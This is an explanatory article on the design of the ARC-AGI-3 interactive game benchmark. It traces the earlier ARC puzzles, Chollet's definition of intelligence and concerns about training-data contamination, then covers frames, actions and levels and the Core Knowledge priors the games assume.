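# The design of the ARC-AGI-3 interactive game environments

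## Why the ARC Prize Foundation moved from static puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small turn-based games on which researchers compare AI systems with each other and with people. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and runs prize competitions around them, released the games on 25 March 2026. According to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all of the games at that point, while the best general-purpose AI models scored below 1%. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that by early December OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with one kind of supporting software and 70.3% with another.

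The games are the third in a series that began in 2019 with static puzzles on coloured grids. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first version while at Google, and later founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop. The foundation's first competition was ARC Prize 2024. Many of the games' seemingly odd features, such as the missing instructions and the scoring by number of moves, make sense only in light of the history of those puzzles and the idea of intelligence that Chollet built them to measure.

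### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) criticised researchers for treating high skill at a demanding task, often a board game or a video game, as a sign of progress towards intelligent machines. In people, such skill is evidence of a broader ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that would also help them learn other things. A machine can play well without that ability if its developers write chess knowledge into it or let it practise on a scale no human could match. Chollet calls this "buying" skill, because with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, even a system that learns very badly can perform at a high level.

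Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. The measure has to account for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the test situations differ from the practice (the generalization difficulty). If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew about beforehand, the one that ends up better at them is more intelligent. The formal definition separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. A chess engine that no longer learns is a skill program, and the intelligence behind it belonged largely to the people who wrote it.

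Chollet intended his definition of intelligence as one that a test designer could act on. He did not present it as the "one true" definition or ask for consensus on it, and someone who rejects it as an account of what intelligence is can still find the resulting test informative. The problems in such a test must require only knowledge that every test-taker has, and they must be impossible to prepare for. Most of the difficulties since then have come from the second requirement.

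### The first set of puzzles

Chollet's first attempt at such a test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, or "tasks", whose format Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARC Prize 2024*. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair, the input, into the second, the output. A grid measures at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Then comes a test input without its output. The test-taker has to produce the missing grid, including its size, and has two attempts. A miniature task, invented here, with digits for the colours and 0 for black, might look like this:

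```
           input          output

pair 1     0 0 0          0 0 0
           2 0 0          2 2 2
           0 0 0          0 0 0

pair 2     4 0 0 0        4 4 4 4
           0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
           3 0 0 0        3 3 3 3

test       0 0 0 0 0      ?
           6 0 0 0 0
           0 0 0 0 0
           1 0 0 0 0
```

In both pairs, each coloured cell on the left edge extends into a full row of its colour. So in the answer, the second row fills with colour 6, the fourth fills with colour 1, and the rest stays black. A person doing the task sees coloured squares, but in the Foundation's tests a language model gets only the digits.

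The task requires no language or school knowledge, only concepts such as object, line and direction that small children already have. Every task in the set has its own rule, so working out this one helps little with the others. The Foundation publishes 800 of the tasks and keeps 200 back for scoring.

The puzzles remained difficult for software for about four years. The winner of the first open competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force program search. The software tried combinations of ready-made grid operations until one turned every demonstration input into its output. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of that year, scored 0% on the public tasks. By early 2024 the record was about a third, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold in the meantime, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARC-AGI-2*.

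Two methods then raised scores sharply. Entrants in the 2024 competition used test-time training, briefly retraining their models on the demonstration pairs of each new task, and the best system with published code reached 53.5%. Late that year OpenAI tested a preview of o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. It scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. The higher score was above the nominal human baseline, but spending $20,000 on a puzzle that takes a person half a minute suggests inefficient learning.

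By then, the designers had also found faults in the test. The entries from 2020 had together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, and every entry used some form of brute-force search, so nearly half of the hidden test could be solved with computing power and little reasoning. Every competition since 2020 had used the same hundred hidden tasks. The organisers had given competitors some 10,000 scores on them, and teams could learn a little from each score about which changes to their software suited those particular tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the series, identifies another weakness, that most of the tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning.

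### More rules per puzzle

ARC-AGI-2, which the Foundation announced on 24 March 2025, kept the grids and the ten colours but changed the rules. In an ARC-AGI-2 version of the earlier invented task, the lines might run along the rows when the top right cell is black, but down the columns when it is grey. A line might also stop where it meets an earlier one, so that the order of drawing matters, and take its colour from a small key in one corner that pairs shapes with colours. Each of these rules is as simple as the original one, but the test-taker has to discover all of them from the same few examples and see how they interact.

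The multi-step tasks in ARC-AGI-2 are much harder to solve by blind search. With a library of 100 operations, the number of possible programs grows from 100 at one step to 100 million at four. The tasks are also harder for people, though how much harder is unclear. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the average human time as about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. But in the trials that Chollet and colleagues ran with 407 people while building ARC-AGI-2, the average was 2.7 minutes, which would mean the new tasks take about five times as long as the old ones rather than ten. Ordinary people could still solve them, since the designers kept a task in the scored sets only if at least two testers from the general public had solved it.

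AI systems scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. A released version of o3 fell from 53% to 3%, and the brute-force program that won the 2020 competition fell from 17% to 1.6%. The designers treat any score under 5% as noise.

Scores then rose again. In the 2025 competition, where entries run offline on modest hardware, a team from the chip company NVIDIA won with 24.03%. Commercial models, which did not have these limits, scored higher. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that the startup Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at about $30 a task.

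### Practice by the million

Hidden tasks protect a benchmark against one kind of preparation, memorising the answers. The Foundation came to think that developers had found a way around this protection, perhaps unintentionally, without any tasks being leaked.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the method as a loop. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones and then to solve them. A program checks the solutions, which is easy because a proposed rule either reproduces the demonstration outputs or doesn't. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and starts again. Nobody has to draw or grade a puzzle by hand, so the loop can run to millions of tasks. With that many, almost any hidden puzzle will closely resemble one the model has already practised on, provided that the hidden puzzles are of the same kind as the public ones. The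 model then has little left to learn during the test. Its skill comes from extensive prior experience, so under Chollet's definition the score is no longer evidence of efficient learning.

Artificial training data was already available. By the end of 2024, researchers had released a collection of 400,000 artificial ARC-like tasks. Michael Hodel's program Re-ARC also generates endless new examples of the 400 public training tasks, but these apply the same rules to new grids, so they are a milder form of the problem. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) note in *ARC Prize 2025* that the NVIDIA team's winning entry made heavy use of artificial data.

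It was harder to establish from outside whether the large AI companies had trained their models in this way. The Foundation's one published piece of evidence comes from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer. The prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model wrote in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC tasks do use green for 3 and magenta for 6, but this is a convention that can't be inferred from the digits.

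So it seems clear that the model had seen enough ARC material in training to recognise the format from the digits alone. The public tasks had been online for six years, along with hundreds of shared competition programs and many papers, so a model trained on a large part of the web would ordinarily have come across the colour code. The transcript does not show that Google generated practice puzzles, let alone that Gemini had seen hidden ones. Nor does it show that the familiarity raised the score, since a model that recognises the format still has to solve the puzzle. The Foundation acknowledges that it could not tell whether the exposure was incidental or intentional, and that it was "not precisely sure how much" it helped.

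A more informative test would be to give a model the same puzzles with the digits shuffled or replaced by letters, and see whether its score dropped. This would detect only a dependence on the notation, because a model that had practised on millions of related rules might do just as well with letters.

There is also some evidence that part of the benchmark can be solved without practice. CompressARC, a tiny network by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet it solves at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It solves only 4% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, far too few to explain the commercial models' scores there.

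The later results leave the cause just as uncertain, but they do show that the puzzles can no longer measure much further progress. On 4 December 2026 the Foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had scored 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Faisal counts four teams above 85%, the mark the Foundation had set for its grand prize, all with open-source systems that run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one highly ranked entry of this kind, a group of agents built on a freely available language model. The agents write candidate programs for a puzzle and test them in separate workspaces, and a further agent inspects and revises the results. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Much of this work happens while the system is solving the puzzle, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. But the language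 model also uses what it learned beforehand, and one of the submissions used weights with additional training. The score doesn't separate the two contributions. The Foundation had already said, on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, that 2026 would be the last year of official competition on these puzzles.

### From puzzles to games

The Foundation opened a preview of its first games in July 2025, four months after ARC-AGI-2 came out and months before it published the transcript of Gemini reciting colours. The transcript strengthened the case for a change already under way. The full release of ARC-AGI-3 followed on 25 March 2026.

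The Foundation's argument for games is that they test abilities static puzzles do not. An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 task gives the test-taker all the evidence at the start, along with the goal of producing the missing grid. In a game without instructions, the test-taker has to look for information and decide what goal to pursue. *ARC-AGI-3* presents these as abilities that any independently acting system needs.

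Games also fit the 2019 definition better. In a static puzzle, everyone gets the same three or so examples and is scored only on whether the answer is right. In a game, the player decides how much to explore before pursuing a goal, so a tester can compare an AI's move count with that of a person equally new to the game. ARC Prize expected this to be the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency.

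Switching to games does not by itself end the practice loop, because software can generate games as well as puzzles, and a win can be checked automatically. The Foundation holds that current AI can master any domain that its training covers well and that gives exact feedback on success. A set of similar games would soon meet both conditions. The Foundation therefore decided that its hidden games had to differ in kind from the published ones, whereas its hidden puzzles had come from the same pool as the published puzzles.

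## How an environment works: frames, actions and levels

All 135 games use the same screen format and small set of controls, but their rules differ. The Foundation calls each game an environment and divides it into levels, which the player must complete in order. On each turn, the player sees the current screen and submits one action, and the software returns the resulting screen. Environments have four-character IDs, such as ls20, instead of public titles that might reveal their subjects.

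### What the player sees

A screen, or frame, is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. People see a blocky picture, like an early video game. An AI agent receives the same grid as rows of integers from 0 to 15, which its developers may convert back into a picture. The grid comes with the available actions, the number of levels the player has completed, and the game's status (in progress, won or lost).

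A single action can produce several frames. If a push sends an object sliding across the screen, the player receives the whole slide as a sequence of frames and can act again only once the object has stopped. The board doesn't change between turns, however long the player takes to act.

The frame does not always show everything that matters. Two frames that look alike can belong to different positions, so when the Foundation's testing software maps an environment, it records each position as a frame plus a "hidden state". Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) report in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* that in the last level of ls20, one of the six games in the 2025 preview, the player could see only part of the scene. They also point out that the released games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a key does something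 new in a position that looks familiar, the cause is therefore something out of sight, and a player who remembers earlier turns may be able to work out what it is.

### What the player can do

ARC Prize's *Actions*, a page of the official documentation, lists seven actions and a reset.

| Command | Key for a human player | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ACTION1 to ACTION4 | W, S, A, D or the arrow keys | Usually up, down, left and right |
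| ACTION5 | Space bar or F | Differs by environment: select, rotate, attach and so on |
| ACTION6 | Mouse click | Selects one cell by its coordinates |
| ACTION7 | Ctrl+Z or Cmd+Z | Undoes the last action, in environments that allow it |
| RESET | – | Starts the level again |

Each environment uses only some of these. In ls20 the player has only the four direction keys. In two other public environments, ft09 and vc33, the player can only click, which gives 4,096 possible actions on every turn, one for each cell. Two of the hidden preview games combined the direction keys with clicking, for a total of 4,100. The player can see which commands are available, but not which cells respond to a click. The Foundation added the list of available commands and the undo after the preview, in which many players could not tell which actions were valid and some wanted a way to step back.

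*ARC-AGI-3* defines an action as a command, move or input that affects the state of the environment. Reasoning, running a program and calling another tool do not count. Clicks on empty background do seem to count in practice, although a strict reading of the definition would exclude them because they affect nothing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winning entry in the preview competition began vc33 by using nearly 350 moves on clicks that had no result.

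A player who fails a level, for instance by running out of moves, reaches a game-over state in which RESET is the only valid command. RESET returns the current level to its starting position without undoing completed levels. A player can also reset before failing, on noticing a mistake that can't be repaired. According to *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), a reset counts as an action like any other, and an agent can't return to a completed level or restart the whole game. Human testers similarly had one attempt at each environment and could reset their current level but not go back to earlier ones.

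AI agents have difficulty knowing when to start again. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) describes an early version of game-playing software that voluntarily restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games without completing one. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) used a short script to issue a reset at game over and instructed a general-purpose coding agent never to issue one itself. This closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between that agent and one with software designed for ARC-AGI-3. The script gave the agent no new information about the games. Part of the gain may have come from extra computation, because the experiment did not measure its effect separately.

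### What the player is told

According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and AI models start with the same short prompt, which tells them that they are playing a game and should win. Both also learn which actions are available, but not that ARC Prize is running the test. On the preview website, the start screen told people that they would have to play to discover the "controls, rules, and goal".

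The same words can leave a person better informed than a model, so the Foundation's conclusion that neither had an informational advantage is fair only as far as the wording goes. Someone who presses the up arrow already expects something to move up, while the name ACTION1 doesn't suggest a direction. A person also sees a maze, while a model may receive 4,096 numbers.

### A first level, turn by turn

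The Foundation says the environments test four abilities: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. These are fairly easy to tell apart in the opening of ls20.

Banwait describes a first frame with no labels. The floor is a maze of square tiles, each five cells wide, so the screen is about a dozen tiles across. The floor has a blue and orange square on it and, some distance away, a small plus sign in white and light grey. Further up the screen, directly above the square, a small blue shape sits in a black box that the player can enter only from below. A larger blue shape, a yellow bar and three small red squares are around the edge of the screen.

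Exploration means acting to get information that the environment does not otherwise provide. The player doesn't yet know which object the keys control, if any. Pressing "up" moves the blue and orange square one tile up and shortens the yellow bar. This suggests that the square is the player's character and that the bar shows how many moves are left. Pressing "up" again would mostly confirm this. Moving to the plus sign, six tiles from the start, would reveal more, so part of exploring well is choosing which test to make next.

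Modelling means turning such observations into a world model, a set of rules general enough to predict what an action will do. After seeing the square move when keys are pressed, for example, the player might infer that each arrow key moves it one tile unless a wall is in the way, and that each move uses up some of the bar. These rules also cover moves the player hasn't tried. When the square reaches the plus sign, the large blue shape at the edge of the screen changes, although nothing on the board connects the two. The player has to notice the change and explain it. The best explanation is that the shape is a symbol the player carries, and that the plus sign transforms it.

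A player can observe an action's effect correctly and still fail to build a model of the environment from it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found this to be the most common failure in 160 recorded runs by the two commercial AI models. In the environment cd82, for example, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never inferred that it could reproduce the target picture in the corner by rotating the container before applying paint.

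Goal-setting means choosing a future state to aim for without being told what counts as winning. The first frame of ls20 contains a clue. The large shape at the edge is the same figure as the small one in the black box, but drawn at twice the size and rotated a quarter turn. A reasonable guess is that the player should make the symbols match and then take the square into the box. The player can't confirm this beforehand because, as Rudakov and colleagues note, completing a level is the only feedback. In one of the runs that ARC Prize examined, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out rows of bricks. A player with that idea can explore carefully and plan sensibly but still make no progress.

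Planning and execution means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal, carrying it out, and adjusting the plan when something unexpected happens. In the first level, the plan is to go to the plus sign, check that the carried symbol now matches the one in the box, and enter the box from below. If the symbol still doesn't match, the next step is to visit the plus sign again.

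The later levels require more planning. In the preview version, the second level added objects that refilled the bar, and from the third level on the symbol's colour had to match as well. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, wrote a partial solver for ls20 by hand and found that the route-finding could become quite involved. The square must be able to reach the next object with its remaining moves and still have enough left to reach the one after that. If the bar runs out, the level returns to its starting position. The version of the first level that the Foundation analysed allows three lives.

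Only exploration and execution use moves. Modelling and goal-setting happen in the player's head, or in a model's reasoning, so an observer who has only the list of moves must infer them. A single move can also be both exploration and execution. For example, stepping on the plus sign for the first time is an experiment, but it may also make the symbols match.

### Environments without a character

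In ls20, the player steers one object around a map. In ft09 and vc33, the player has no such character and acts on the whole arrangement from outside. ARC Prize chose these three games for the preview because they represent different types of game.

ft09 is a puzzle about patterns. The screen shows patterns that a grid has to satisfy, and the player changes the grid by clicking on it. Sawtell-Rickson describes it as a constraint satisfaction problem, one in which several conditions must all hold at once. Some of the patterns overlap, so a change that satisfies one can break another, and a player who fixes them one by one without thinking about the order may go round in circles. In later levels of the preview version, the player could no longer change the grid directly and had to use tools that affected it.

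In vc33, the player adjusts several volumes of white material by clicking switches. Each click moves material from one container to another, so it rises in one as it falls in the other. The aim is to line up a coloured block with a mark of the same colour on the wall. The difficulty is that every adjustment takes material from somewhere else. The first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth about 50.

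The same four abilities apply here, but in different proportions. Four key presses are enough to try every control in ls20. In ft09 and vc33, trying every control would take 4,096 clicks, and the result of each might depend on the clicks before it. That number exaggerates the difficulty for anyone who sees objects and not just cells, since most people would click on whatever looks like a button and assume that all parts of it do the same thing. Rudakov and colleagues tested how much this assumption helps. A program that acted at random completed three levels across ls20, ft09 and vc33 in 4,000 actions per game. When it treated each connected patch of one colour as a single thing to click, it completed five levels of vc33 and two of ft09, still without learning anything. Dividing the picture into objects therefore removes a large part of the exploration problem in these two games.

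### How this differs from the static puzzles

The earlier puzzles also required test-takers to find an unstated rule. Almost everything else about the situation has changed.

| | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 puzzle | ARC-AGI-3 environment |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence | The designer, who supplies all of it at the start | The player, by acting |
| Is the goal given? | Yes: produce the missing grid | No, beyond the instruction to win |
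| What errors cost | Nothing until the test-taker submits; two attempts | Moves, and sometimes the whole attempt at a level |
| Does learning carry over? | Hardly, since each task has its own rule | Yes: later levels keep earlier mechanics and add to them |
| What testers can measure | Whether the answer is right | Levels completed and actions used on each |

In a static puzzle, a player can easily check a theory against every example. In ls20, a player has no evidence of what the plus sign does until they visit it. A wrong theory therefore does more damage in a game, because it also determines where the player looks next, and a player who thinks the plus sign is decoration will walk around it.

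The difference over goals is largest in the first level. Once the player has matched the symbols in ls20 and seen the level end, the goal of the second level is mostly clear, and the player mainly has to discover the new mechanic. The player still has to infer correctly why the first level ended, because the environment shows only that it did.

In a static puzzle, the test-taker can fill in a grid and erase it, and only the submitted answer counts. In an environment, a move made to try something out counts as much as a move towards the goal. Undo is also an action by the Foundation's definition, because it changes the state of the environment, so a mistake followed by an undo counts as two actions.

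Static tasks share no rules, so a solver could forget each puzzle after finishing it and lose very little. In ls20, a player who did the same would have to spend actions at the start of every level finding out which object the keys move. The rules carry over from one level to the next, but the map changes, so the player can't reuse the same route. Rudakov and colleagues see this as an obstacle for learning algorithms, because the connection between levels is "highly abstract".

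A game records every move in order, so a researcher can see where a player wandered, when the moves became purposeful, and how many moves that took. A finished grid shows little about how the test-taker arrived at it.

### Why the games are turn-based

The environments are turn-based because the Foundation wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning. In a real-time game, a person who understood the rules could still lose by pressing keys too slowly. A language model that needs a minute to produce each reply could also lose, because the situation would have changed by the time it replied. With turns, slow and fast players face the same position, and their move counts are comparable.

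Human testing and the official competition both have time limits, but these don't affect the score. The Foundation asked human testers to finish an environment within about 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. Competition entries have nine hours for the entire hidden set.

Because thinking is unlimited and only submitted moves count, an agent can do much of its playing outside the environment. Banwait's agent can write a small program that imitates the environment, search it for a winning path, and then submit up to 100 moves at once. A person can also rehearse moves mentally, but not thousands of them. Simulated play needn't be a flaw in the test. An agent that discovers the rules through play and writes its own imitation of the game has done the modelling that the Foundation wants to see. The case is different if a developer who already knew the games supplied most of the imitation.

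Turn-based play also removes the pressure to see and react quickly, but the player still has to make out what is on the board. Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. The model used between 200 and 300 actions without finishing when given the raw integers, but needed only 12 to 24 when given a picture of the same board. This was a single trial, so the exact figures are weak evidence, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model reading digits has trouble seeing where the walls are. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception is not what limits the best models, because some of them can win from the same frames when a developer's software supplies the right strategy. Both observations can be true if that software also helps the model read the board.

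## Core Knowledge priors: what a player may be assumed to know

New players of ls20 get no instructions, but when they see a coloured square among walls, they already expect it to hold together as it moves and to stop when it meets a wall. The designers' rule is that an environment may rely only on basic knowledge of this sort, called Core Knowledge priors, which everyone is supposed to have from early childhood. If a game also relies on things people learn later, a low move count may show only that a player has met similar games before.

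### The theory from developmental psychology

In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) proposed that infants start with a few separate mental systems, each for one kind of thing, and that people build their later skills on these. They argued against two common views, that the mind is a single all-purpose learning system and that it is a large collection of specialised ones.

The system for objects is the best studied. It relies on the principles of cohesion (an object moves as one connected piece), continuity (it follows an unbroken path) and contact (objects don't affect each other from a distance). Infants expect agents, but not inanimate things, to have goals and pursue them efficiently. The number system gives a rough sense of quantity. Six-month-olds can tell two sets apart when one is twice as large as the other, and adults need a difference of only 15% to 30%. The system for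 space represents the shape of the surroundings, so a disoriented small child can use the layout of the walls to reorient.

The same abilities, with similar limits, appear in very different minds, which is part of the evidence that these systems are basic. Infants can keep track of about three objects at once, and adults can track three or four. The Munduruku, an Amazonian people with no words for exact numbers above three, compare large quantities as accurately as educated French adults.

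Scientific American has called the theory bold but still controversial, and the list of systems has grown. Spelke's *Precis of What Babies Know* lists at least six, separating places from geometry and adding social beings. Much of this uncertainty hardly matters for a test that compares adults with machines, since a notion can be innate or learned by the age of two as long as every test-taker has it.

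### From a theory to a design rule

Chollet thought a test should assume a fixed stock of knowledge about the world, as close as possible to what people are born with, and that its designers should list that stock in full. Tasks therefore can't use language, learned symbols such as arrows, concepts such as "cat", or activities like chess that some people have practised. He wanted to control for knowledge about the world because a developer can add to it without making a system any better at learning. He did not want to control for the inborn assumptions that guide learning itself, such as those about cause and effect, because he regarded them as part of the intelligence under test.

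Chollet also wrote that nobody should use such a test on a system with more prior knowledge than the test assumes. Taken literally, this rule would exclude every frontier model, since all of them have learned a lot about arrows, cats and chess from their training data. The Foundation tests them anyway and tries to make the extra knowledge useless. ARC Prize claims that its environments do without "the cultural knowledge a model would usually lean on".

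### What is on the list

The priors that *ARC-AGI-3* lists differ somewhat from those that Chollet gave for the first puzzles.

| Prior | 2019 puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Cells form objects by colour or position; objects persist behind others and affect each other by contact | Coherent, lasting things that can move, collide or hide one another |
| Geometry and topology | Lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, containment, copying | Symmetry, rotation, inside and outside, connectedness, holes |
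| Physics | No separate entry | Gravity, momentum, bouncing |
| Agents | Goal-directedness, as helpful but perhaps not necessary | Some objects act with intent and pursue goals |
| Number | Counting, sorting, comparing, adding and subtracting, up to about 10 | No entry |

Some of the changes follow from the move to games, where objects can actually fall, chase something or try to reach a target. Nothing can do this in a static grid, which has no time in it, although a person may find it useful to imagine that a line is "trying" to reach a target.

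The physics entry includes gravity, momentum and bouncing, which are not among Spelke and Kinzler's principles for objects. They also report that infants have no system for reasoning about liquids or piles of sand, yet the white material in the public environment vc33 behaves much like a liquid. The game is still fair to people because every adult has poured water, but they probably understand liquids from experience like this rather than from core knowledge.

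The list of priors oddly omits number. The designers ban digits, but people can count without them, and the environments use quantities. In ls20, for instance, the three small red squares presumably show how many lives are left. The game is allowed to use number, since it is one of Spelke and Kinzler's four systems, but the list is less complete than Chollet's own standard requires.

Pfister and Jud (2025) had already made this complaint about the 2019 list in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*. Several of the old puzzles need the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which Chollet did not mention. They also found it unclear how far a designer may go in deriving new concepts from listed ones. Addition leads to multiplication, which some of the puzzles use, and from there to division and prime numbers. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) calls the required knowledge "enormously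 open-ended", because even recognising an object may depend on context. The restriction to Core Knowledge clearly rules out a spelling game, but it leaves designers much discretion.

### What the designers leave out

Environments never contain letters, numbers, recognisable pictures of real things such as flowers or keys, or cultural conventions such as green for "go". These exclusions are easier to check than the assumed priors.

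The four-character IDs, which replace the designers' own longer names, serve the same purpose. Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), a podcast interview with a team of competitors, calls ls20 "the Locksmith game". The ID appears to keep only the initials of that name. A person who hears the full name before the first move will look for something that works as a key. A language model would probably do the same, because keys and doors are common in its training text.

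### What people rely on in an unfamiliar game

An experiment shows how much players can infer from a picture of a key. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that hid or disrupted different kinds of prior knowledge but kept the same underlying structure and shortest route. A separate group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. The players knew they should finish quickly, but not what finishing involved.

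| Version of the game | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (for example, ice cream for spikes) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
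| Plain blocks, with identical-looking decoys all over the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

The version with plain blocks is the closest to an ARC-AGI-3 environment. Nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original, but only 42 of the 120 players did with plain blocks. In the original, players could tell from the pictures what to do and in what order, which is the information ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to leave out.

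Even with plain blocks, people finished in a few minutes. They could still see which things stood out from the background, and they went to look at those. Adding decoys removed this clue and hurt their performance more than replacing the pictures had. Dubey and colleagues noticed that the most useful knowledge was also the earliest to develop. Infants have a primitive notion of objects by about two months, and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. This is good evidence for the Foundation's approach, since a designer can make much of the later knowledge useless in a game and still let people use what helps them most.

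The extra difficulty could have come from busier pictures. To check, Dubey and colleagues tested a learning program with no knowledge of the world on a smaller version of the game. Hiding the objects or their meanings made no significant difference to the program. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in preference for visual similarity.

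That preference is missing from the ARC-AGI-3 list, although it was the second most important prior in the human results. A player who has seen one plus sign transform the symbol in ls20 expects the next plus sign to do the same. Without that expectation, the player would have to test every object separately. The Foundation could answer that this is an assumption about how to learn, and that Chollet counted such assumptions as part of intelligence. He admitted that the boundary between them and knowledge about the world is partly subjective.

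When every visual clue was hidden, people moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. A game with no usable priors would therefore be close to unplayable for people as well as machines. The experiment can't show how much experience with earlier video games helped, because all the players may have had some. Dubey and colleagues mention habits such as expecting a game to have a goal, or to progress by moving up and to the right, but they left these for later research.

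### Lives, bars, buttons and locks

Several features of the ARC-AGI-3 environments look like things people learn from video games or other technology. For example, a fixed number of lives is an arcade convention. Infants have no such expectation, though a player who has never met the idea can discover it by failing once.

The yellow bar in ls20 is a harder case. Anyone can see that it gets shorter with each move, but a player can't tell from core knowledge whether an empty bar is good or bad. In the interview, a member of the competing team said that AI agents often decide that emptying the bar is the goal, which seems obviously wrong to a person. That is probably because people have seen fuel gauges and health bars. Someone who hadn't could test the idea only by using up an entire attempt at the level.

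A clickable shape draws on both core knowledge and later learning. People pick out a coloured patch and try it first because they see it as an object, an assumption that also helped the simple program that Rudakov and colleagues tested. But clicking a switch in one place to change something in another goes against the principle of contact, as does the plus sign in ls20, which alters a shape at the far edge of the screen. Players have to set aside what they assumed as infants, which adults do easily after years of using light switches and computers.

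The ban on pictures of keys does not remove the lock-and-key structure from ls20, which ARC Prize itself describes as a game of "key combinations". According to Spelke and Kinzler, infants have no special system for artifacts, so the idea of a lock must come later. A player can use geometry, which is one of the Core Knowledge priors, to guess that the two versions of the symbol belong together. But someone who has used a key will more readily guess that making them match lets the player in.

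Because ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, a player who already has the learned notion can score higher on all four features by needing fewer experiments. The designers could argue that none of the features requires the notion, since a player without it can find out by experiment, but that defence would have suited the old puzzles better.

### Whether gamers have an advantage

The team in the interview comes from Tufa Labs, a small research lab that Faisal lists as the winner of the first milestone prize in the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Machine Learning Street Talk discloses that Tufa Labs also sponsors the podcast. The team thinks experience with games matters a great deal. One member showed an environment to a friend who plays computer games professionally, and the friend saw the goal at once and finished the first level within three seconds, without a wasted move. This is only one person on one level,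 and first levels are easy by design. The friend may also be a fast learner, as professional players may be in general.

The team also argues more generally that most people who can play these games have already played many others, and have learned ways of approaching them that an AI developer has to supply through software. When the interviewer asked about people on a remote island who had never used a computer, one team member thought they would fail at first but would learn if they got a new game every day, with far less training than an AI model needs. On this view, testers bring years of practice at other kinds of games to their first encounter with these.

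A maze consists of walls that block movement and paths that connect, and both are close to what Spelke and Kinzler describe. They also cite evidence that people with little or no schooling can use the geometry in pictures. Another member therefore seems to have been too quick to choose the maze as an example on the grounds that no newborn has a concept of one. The learned concept does add the expectation that there is somewhere to get to, which is most of the goal in ls20.

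The team's remarks about colour are stronger evidence against the claim that the games contain no conventions. In games made by people, dull colours tend to mean background or walls, and bright ones mean things to interact with. When the team swapped the colours or rotated the picture, the environments became significantly harder for people and for the team's software. The team gave no figures, but Dubey and colleagues measured a similar effect in their own game. Turning it on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time from 1.8 minutes to about 3, and reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect. The ARC-AGI-3 controls keep the usual directions.

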